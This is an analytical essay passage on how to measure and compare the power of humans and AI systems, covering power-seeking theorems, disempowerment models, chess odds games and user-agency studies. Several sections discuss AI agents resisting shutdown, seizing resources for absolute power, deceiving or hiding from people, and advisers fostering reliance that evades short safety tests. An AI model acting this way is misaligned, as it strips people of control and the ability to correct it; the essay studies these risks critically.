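Tarsney assumes almost nothing about what the agents want. Their goals are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goal in advance and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. By his test, agents would generally pursue a given notion of power if such an agent is more likely than not to choose the option with more of it, whichever distribution of this kind its goals come from. Tarsney counts how many agents prefer an option, not how strongly they prefer it, so his test needs no common scale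 for comparing their preferences.

He tests four ways to say that one option offers more power than another.

| The more powerful option's set of lotteries | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Contains the other set and more | More likely than not |
| Surrounds the other set on every side | Practically certain |
| Contains the other set and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
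| Surrounds the other set, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely than not |

The set of options with three open doors contains the set with two but doesn't surround it. An H that dislikes the third room has no reason to prefer the larger set. Tarsney suggests that extra money or energy might let an agent surround its earlier options, because either would help with every goal.

Relabelling lets us say that any two open rooms offer as much power as any other two. This lets us rank more pairs of options, but it weakens the prediction about behaviour. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can accept a single lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3, or it can choose between two other lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The pair offers more power once we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2. Yet everyone who prefers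 outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the single lottery and everyone with the opposite preference takes the pair, so each option attracts half of the agents.

Many pairs remain unranked under all four definitions, and Tarsney proves that no other definition can rank every pair and still define power as something agents would generally pursue. His proof uses two options, which we can illustrate with three rooms. H can rule out one room and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. Or H can favour one room, getting it with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5.

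| What the rooms are worth to H | Rule out a room | Favour a room |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1/2 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Tarsney calls the agent in the first row easy to please, because it only needs to avoid one bad outcome. The agent in the last row is hard to please and needs help towards one good outcome. Tarsney's assumptions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are like the one in the first row, and another in which nearly all are like the one in the last. Whichever option we call more powerful, most agents would choose the other under one of these distributions.

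Even a reasonable-looking measure of power can rank options differently from how an agent would. Tarsney considers finding the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes, then averaging these probabilities over all the sets. In this example, ruling out a room scores 0.69 and favouring one scores 0.65, but the hard-to-please agent would still rather favour a room.

Tarsney's result depends on assuming little about how the agents' goals arise. If each room's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents would rule out a room rather than favour one, and the average values are 0.625 for ruling one out and 0.6 for favouring one. We can therefore rank the options once we know how the goals arise. We have some evidence about this for people but much less for a future AI, and a distribution that suits H may not suit A.

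Each agent could even think that the other has more power. Suppose H is easy to please and can favour a room in its own building, while A is hard to please and can rule out a room in another building. Each would prefer the other's right, so both would gain by swapping.

### Power over someone else

Political scientists met the problem of comparing power long before AI researchers did. In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount of power by a difference between two probabilities:

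M = P(B does x if A acts) − P(B does x if A does not act)

Dahl's example is a student who has a one per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at one per cent, M is 0 and the request gives Dahl no power here.

M has a natural scale, but it measures power over only one kind of behaviour by one set of people. For example, Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought we couldn't say who had more power without first deciding that the two relationships were comparable. He saw no valid way to combine the kind of behaviour,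 the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale.

Dahl considered a strict rule under which A controls a wider range of behaviour than B only if A can bring about everything B can and at least one thing more. This is the same idea as the dominance order, and it also leaves many pairs unranked because each agent can bring about something the other can't. In his example, Dahl can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed, so the rule ranks neither father above the other.

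Dahl concluded that researchers must decide what counts as comparable based on what they want to find out. For example, in rankings of 34 United States senators, Pat McCarran came last in influence on foreign policy but was in the top third on taxes and the economy. A single ranking over all votes would have hidden this difference.

The ranking also had a weakness that Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. He and his colleagues could see how senators voted but not what they did beforehand. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way would appear highly influential, even if he influenced nobody. An AI adviser would look powerful in the same way if it recommended what it predicted people would do anyway, and we judged it only by how often they did what it recommended.

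M also differs from the loss of power measured in earlier sections. If A closes H's favourite room and H goes to the next best one, M is 1 for H's entering the second room. M is also 1 if A persuades H to leave a burning building. *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015) explains that Dahl's concept is not zero-sum and implies nothing about what the influenced agent prefers. So evidence that A influences H does not show that H has lost anything.

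In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi thought that a measure of power should include two opportunity costs as well as effects on behaviour. These are the value of what A gives up to exert influence and the value of what B would give up by refusing. He called the second the strength of A's power. His companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (1962), extended the amount and strength of power to groups whose members have power over one another.

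The time and effort needed to influence people matter when comparing the power of humans and AI systems. Suppose a campaigner and an AI can each persuade a thousand people to sign a petition, but the campaigner needs a year of full-time work and the AI needs a few minutes. Their effects on this petition are equal, but the AI can go on to a hundred others. What people lose by refusing matters too. An AI has less power over someone who can ignore its advice without loss than over someone whose employer dismisses anyone who ignores it.

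Even when we account for costs, we still need a common scale to compare agents. We can compare the campaigner's effort with what else the campaigner could have done, and the AI's computing time with its other uses. But to say which of them gave up more, we need a unit such as money, and an hour's wages may matter far more to the campaigner than the same sum does to the AI.

### Different measures for humans and AI

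Oberman uses separate measures for the human and the AI. He defines the human's power by what the human can guarantee, and the AI's power by how far its messages can move events away from the course they would take without the AI. He wants the ability to destroy things to count as power for the AI, even if destruction serves no goal, because it is part of the threat.

The AI's score runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest change it could make to the probability of any event, averaged over discounted time. Suppose H would certainly enter its favourite room and stay there. An AI that could send H to the second-best room would score close to 1, and so would an AI that could get H to burn the building down, though H's guaranteed value would be much lower in the second case. We can therefore use each score to track one agent's power over time, but subtracting the AI's score from H's would be meaningless.

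Even a valid common measure would not show who would win a conflict. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another proposed. Each friend can bring about any outcome, given how the others will behave, so all of them have absolute power at once. As with the summed POWERs in matching pennies, they can't all use this power to get different things. Tarsney expects that agents who want different things and won't defer to each other are at least partly rivals for power, but he leaves the formal question open.

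### Adding up power across people

An AI that tries to raise the power of many people needs to combine their figures somehow. Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

where I_h(s) is the power of person h in bits, the sum runs over all the people, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much priority the weakest people get. The table shows P for two people when ξ is 1.

| Power of the two people, in bits | P |
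|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.91 |
| 3 and 10 | 2.99 |
| 3 and unlimited | 3 |

In each of the first two rows, the people have 6 bits of power in total, but P is much lower when the split is unequal. In the last two, raising the stronger person's power from 10 bits to infinity adds only 0.01 to P. Heitzig and Potham intended both effects. They require P to rise when power shifts from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the weaker person doesn't become the stronger one, and to stay the same when an all-powerful person is added.

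They also prove that if everyone has 1 bit of choice, taking that bit from one person can't be made up for by any gain, however large, to k others when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Each person adds 2^−ξ to the sum at 1 bit and 1 at zero bits, so the loss adds 1 − 2^−ξ. Giving k people unlimited power removes only k · 2^−ξ, which is less than the loss adds when k is below 2^ξ − 1. When k equals 2^ξ − 1, the two amounts match only in the limit, so no finite gain is enough.

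At ξ = 1, this protects a person against gains to one other person, but not to two. If one person loses their only choice while two others each rise from 1 bit to more than 2 bits, P increases. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to everyone else on Earth would need a ξ of about 33. An extra fraction of a bit for someone would then count more than eight billion times as much as the same fraction for someone who has 1 bit more.

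Giving strong priority to the weakest also has drawbacks. Suppose ξ is 1, one person has 0 bits of power, and another has 10. Raising the weaker person's power by 0.0015 bits increases P more than any gain to the other person could. If the weaker person is very hard to help, A may spend nearly all its effort on improvements that person would hardly notice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

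This aversion doesn't always lead to equal shares. Heitzig and Potham find that A splits a resource equally if power grows in proportion to it, or more slowly. But suppose two people could each gain 8 bits of power from a machine, and half a machine is useless. When ξ is 1, giving each person half leaves P at −1, while giving one of them the whole machine raises it to almost 0.

The formula works only if a bit means the same for everyone. Heitzig and Potham require P to depend only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. This rules out favouritism, but also any correction for errors in the individual figures. If A's designers list one person's goals in more detail than another's, the first person seems more powerful and gets less help. The same happens if A overrates how reliably the first person carries out plans.

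Differences in patience have the same effect. Suppose two people can each reach one goal for certain in ten steps and have no other goals. If the patient person has a discount factor of 0.99 and the impatient person 0.9, their capabilities are 0.90 and 0.35. At ζ = 2, the impatient person has 2.75 bits less power, although both have the same opportunities. At ξ = 1, a small gain in bits for the impatient person counts almost seven times as much as the same gain for the patient one.

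P also falls when a person is added, unless that person has unlimited power. One person with 3 bits gives a P of 3 when ξ is 1, and two such people give a P of 2. In Heitzig and Potham's model the set of people is fixed, so A can't raise P by reducing their number. They expect questions about who counts, and about populations of different sizes, to arise when the method is applied on a large scale. If A could affect how many people are born, this formula would give it a reason to prefer fewer births even if every child would have a wide range of choices, so A would need a different one.

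## When a weaker agent keeps its options

Heitzig and Potham designed an A that would try to raise people's power. If a more capable A has some other goal, whether H keeps its options depends first on whether A gains anything by taking what H needs. Even if A would gain, H may have enough resources to hold out, or A may do better by trading with H than by dispossessing it. H could also lose options without anyone trying to take them.

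### What A gains by taking

An agent with a discount factor close to 1 cares mainly about where it ends up. Suppose it could stay forever in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If its rewards for the ten states are drawn independently from the same distribution, being switched off has the highest reward for only one goal in ten. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this and conclude that far-sighted agents would usually stop people from switching them off if they could.

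The theorem concerns which states a lone agent prefers to end up in. The conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense extrapolates from this result. It also requires that resources would help the agent reach those states and that the agent would have to take them from someone else.

According to Tarsney, theorems about power-seeking often give no prediction, because many options can't be ranked by power. The prediction is stronger when an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer anything else to it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

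How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it already has. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to A, a failed attempt is worth 0, and leaving things as they are is worth v. A then makes the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than v. If v is 0.5, A needs a chance above 50 per cent, but if A has a modest goal that is already 99 per cent secure, it needs a chance above 99 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks we will learn relatively little from the theorems if AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

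Even if A gained absolute power, H's retained value would depend on what A did with it, which Tarsney's argument doesn't settle.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity. He separates three claims, from weakest to strongest: power would help with many goals, many agents would pursue it, and many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

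The usual informal argument is that training will give AI systems goals their designers didn't intend. Thorstad agrees that this happens, but the argument requires systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. A system that values green tea slightly too much has an unintended goal but threatens no one. The known examples of goals going wrong in training mostly come from simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests.

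Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cure for cancer, and it refused. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do while carrying out a long task of its own.

His best objection to the theorems is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep for ever. If there are 90 such states and nine others where the agent could stay, random rewards make one of the sheep-counting states the best for ten goals in eleven. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose Dreamland. If we accept this, we have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. We could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting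 states alike, but then we would no longer be counting states, which is how we concluded that agents avoid being switched off.

I think this argument succeeds against using the theorems to predict what real systems will want. The number of states in a model depends on how finely the modeller divides the world, as with the chairs in Heitzig and Potham's list of goals. Thorstad adds that relabelling an agent's goals tells us little about the goals it could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he was ever likely to have. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more relabellings that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal.

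None of this shows that A would leave H alone. Thorstad finds a gap in the case for catastrophe but doesn't claim to prove the opposite. He also attacks a much stronger claim than the one that matters for H's retained value, since H could lose half of what it could attain without any permanent catastrophe. He accepts that AI agents may sometimes pursue power, as people do. In the gridworld maze, A gained from being able to shut H in a corridor even though A's goal was unrelated to H's.

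So the theorems give a reason to expect some conflict when A's goal always benefits from more resources and A has a good chance of getting them. How often trained systems will have such goals is an empirical question that theorems about randomly drawn goals can't answer.

### Whether resources make up for skill

If A does want what H has, H may still start with far more of it. Chess offers a way to measure how much that helps, because a strong player can give a weaker opponent odds by starting without a piece. On the usual Elo scale of skill, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent.

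Early results favoured the side with more pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who put his own rating at about 1100, played ten games against the chess program Stockfish, which started without its queen, and lost only one. He estimated that he would win about half his games if Stockfish started without both bishops, but only 2 per cent if it started without a rook. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reached a similar conclusion by arithmetic. A pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so AlphaZero, rated about 3500, should play at about 1500 without its queen and lose reliably to any grandmaster.

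But Stockfish plays for its guaranteed value, meaning that it assumes its opponent will find the best replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses to perfect play, so this assumption gives it little help in choosing one. Commenters on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out that a strong human in the same position would complicate the game and set traps, because weaker players make mistakes.

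The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions for odds games, designed on the assumption that the opponent is a strong but fallible human. The table shows how these versions did against players much better than titotal.

| What Leela gave up | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 87.5% of 16 games |
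| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 games |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Mostly international masters, the rank below grandmaster | About 3 minutes | Over 86% of 300 games |

The knight result comes from *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, says there that other top-50 players had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that Nakamura later lost a blitz match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

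The rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). A master who starts a rook ahead of another master would expect to win nearly every game. The players in Jerusalem had long thinking times and prize money for wins and draws, but they scored 29 per cent against Leela. Compared with playing a human of equal strength, they kept less than a third of the value of their extra rook. Nobody won a game with a Stockfish accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

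Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an open challenge in which Leela played without its queen, with a prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. After the first 300 games, the organisers gave players an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, then succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32. At this slower speed, Leela performed like a player with a classical rating of about 2614, the level of a strong grandmaster.

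All these reports come from people who work on the project, though anyone can replay many of the games online. Several of the samples are small. Many of the Jerusalem players were between 12 and 23, and young players are often better than their ratings, so Leela's performance there may have been stronger than it looks.

Extra material still helps a great deal, since none of these players would have had a realistic chance without it. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games a player rated about 2400 breaks even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. But the advantage H needs has kept growing as the programs improve. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave an early estimate of about 1800 for the program's rating without a queen on the chess website Lichess. By March 2025, Kaufman thought an opponent with the same odds needed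 a rating of about 2550 on that site to break even in blitz. The first estimate is for somewhat slower games, which may explain part of the difference.

Much of the improvement came from predicting human mistakes, and searching further ahead doesn't always help. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that older versions of these programs got better at odds chess as they examined more positions, up to about 800 for queen odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Beyond that, they began to play like an ordinary chess engine, which is worse at odds. The paper's new search method gained about 150 rating points against people online. A's advantage over H therefore depends partly on how well A understands H, as it did in the experiments with fixed policies.

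The weaker player's time to think matters at least as much as its extra pieces. Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical games, a difference of almost 600 points, although Leela played at blitz speed in both. The opponents were different, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that H would keep more of its resources if people had time to deliberate.

### Why chess may mislead

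Chess is a small, closed game in which both players know the rules, see the whole board and take turns moving. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* drew a long discussion of how these features bias the result, and they don't all bias it in the same direction.

Some features of chess favour H. In noughts and crosses, any careful player can draw against any opponent, because the game has so few possible moves that extra skill doesn't help. Chess leaves more room for skill, and the open world leaves more still. Taking turns also protects H. Outside chess, an AI that thinks much faster than people could act a thousand times before they reacted once. An agent with fewer resources could also hide, find allies, deceive people or build up its strength before anyone knew there was a contest, whereas Leela has to start every game at once, with its missing piece in plain sight.

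Other features favour A. A government, unlike a chess player, can change the rules when it is losing. One commenter gave the example of Nazi Germany's plan to flood Britain with forged banknotes, and another replied that Britain could have issued new notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth. Chance also limits what skill can achieve. Even a much more intelligent forecaster couldn't say what the weather will be on a particular day next year. And an AI that depends on people for electricity and servers is in a weaker position than a chess program playing without a queen, because those people can shut it down.

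Chess is also zero-sum. Leela gains nothing by leaving its opponent a rook, so we can learn from the results how well H could defend its resources against an A that wanted H to lose, but not whether A would attack. The results are most useful as a warning about intuition. In 2023 many people thought it obvious that a missing queen would cancel out superhuman skill, but at fast time limits they were wrong by many hundreds of rating points.

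### Whether A would rather trade

A more capable agent might leave H its resources because it profits from dealing with H. Economists since David Ricardo have argued that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose A and H can each make machine parts or meals.

| | Parts per hour | Meals per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| H | 1 | 4 |

To make four meals, A gives up four parts, while H gives up only one. If A buys four meals from H for two parts, A saves two parts and H earns one more than it could have made in the same hour. H has a comparative advantage in cooking, even though A cooks 25 times as fast.

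Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein build on this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that if AI systems have no legal rights, they and humans may each have reason to attack the other first. If AI systems could own property and make enforceable contracts, both sides would have something to lose by ending the relationship.

The difficulty is that A will never pay more than four parts for an hour of H's cooking, because A could make the meals itself in 2.4 minutes. Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all valuable work. In the model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero. But if computing power is scarce and has valuable uses elsewhere, A has good reason to leave some work to people like H, whose wages could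 be high even though their share of income is tiny.

However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that H can live on the wage, as Matthew Barnett points out in *AGI Could Drive Wages Below Subsistence Level* (2025). In the example, suppose H has to rent the land and buy the energy it needs, and A could use the same land and energy to run another copy of itself. A would be willing to pay up to 100 parts an hour for them, but H earns at most four. A therefore outbids H, and H goes hungry even though every trade between them was voluntary and worth making.

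If H owns the land, it can rent it to A for up to 100 parts an hour and live well without cooking. H's retained value then comes almost entirely from its property rather than its labour, which protects H only as long as A respects that property. A would gain 100 parts an hour by seizing the land, but gains at most three parts for each hour H works by trading for meals, since H would refuse less than the one part it could make alone. The prospect of buying H's meals therefore deters A only if seizing and holding the land would use up more than about 97 parts an hour.

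A weaker agent's skill at producing goods doesn't by itself stop A from taking them, so the argument from trade depends on how much A would lose by taking instead of trading. Courts, armies, the ability to switch A off and A's need for people to maintain its hardware can all increase that loss. Some of these deterrents may weaken as A becomes more capable.

Thorstad reports a different argument for restraint, made by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow argues that an agent that wants to preserve its own options might not want to disempower humans, since that could leave it with fewer agents to interact with. This may give A a reason to keep people around, but A could do that without leaving them free to choose, as a zoo does with its animals. For H to keep its options, A would have to benefit from H's freedom to choose, for example because A wants honest information about what people like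 or inventions it couldn't predict. Those benefits may be real, but it is hard to say whether they would be large enough.

### Losing options without an adversary

In the cases so far, A has either wanted H's resources or decided against taking them. Oberman describes how H can lose power to an adviser that wants only approval. A driver starts asking an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could no longer find the way alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and nobody has forced the driver to do anything.

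Oberman models this by letting reliance grow with use. If ε_t is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice on turn t, then

ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ) · ε_t + η · (1 − ε_t)

η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the person starts with no reliance, they follow the advice 54 per cent of the time after ten turns and 67 per cent in the long run. In the earlier example with a valuable task and an easy one, the long-run rate lowers the value they can guarantee themselves on each turn from 1 to 0.33, however good the advice is.

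An adviser that seeks approval may have reason to make η large, because encouraging reliance now gives it more influence over later turns. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best policy never builds reliance in a fifteen-round session but does in a sixteen-round one. A safety test with short sessions would miss this. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on influence limits the loss in what the person can guarantee, and that clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, though neither measure restores what the person has already lost.

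This is a mathematical model, and Oberman calls its equation for reliance a caricature. He also notes that it leaves out the decline in people's own skills. Because of that decline, the assistant looks indispensable if our baseline for retained value is what the same driver could do today without it. We would have to use a driver who never had an assistant as the baseline instead.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows.

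1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI systems become cheaper or better substitutes for people in these roles, and competition pushes each firm and government to use them.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want.
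4. The effects reinforce one another. For example, firms that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each decision may look sensible to whoever makes it. In Yang and colleagues' gridworlds, assistants that weren't built to harm bystanders likewise disempowered them. Here, though, a user can also be a bystander, because they may benefit from their own assistant but lose more from everyone else's.

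The first step is the strongest, since states' dependence on their citizens has clearly helped citizens bargain. The third is less certain. Pensioners are not essential to production in most countries, yet they keep considerable political influence because they vote. People who own shares or land might also keep their income when their labour is no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting and ownership depend on institutions that AI could also change. This makes the argument hard to test early, because H might be richer than ever while the institutions that protect H's wealth gradually stop depending on H. A measure of what people currently get would then rise while the value they could guarantee fell.

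### What researchers have measured in use

Benjamin Sturgeon, Daniel Samuelson and colleagues built *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) to test whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. It covers six kinds of behaviour: asking clarifying questions, avoiding the manipulation of people's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the simulated users' messages and grade the assistants' replies. Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best on the whole but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently more supportive.

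These scores measure replies, but H's retained value depends on what happens to people afterwards. An assistant gets credit for a good clarifying question whether or not the user ends up able to do more. The benchmark also has no baseline of people without an assistant.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, analyses 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, which fits Oberman's concern about advisers that seek approval. The study measures the potential for harm visible in transcripts,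 but doesn't follow people to find out what they could or couldn't do later.

A school experiment comes closer to the comparison we need. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm. The experiment has a proper baseline and separates what students could do with A from what they could do alone. But it covers one skill over a short period, and passing a mathematics exam is only one of many goals a person might have.

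Nobody appears to have measured retained value for a deployed AI system. A study would have to give some people access and withhold it from others long enough for habits and skills to change, then test both groups on a wide range of goals, with and without the assistant. Comparing the groups would still miss losses that affect both, such as a general fall in wages.
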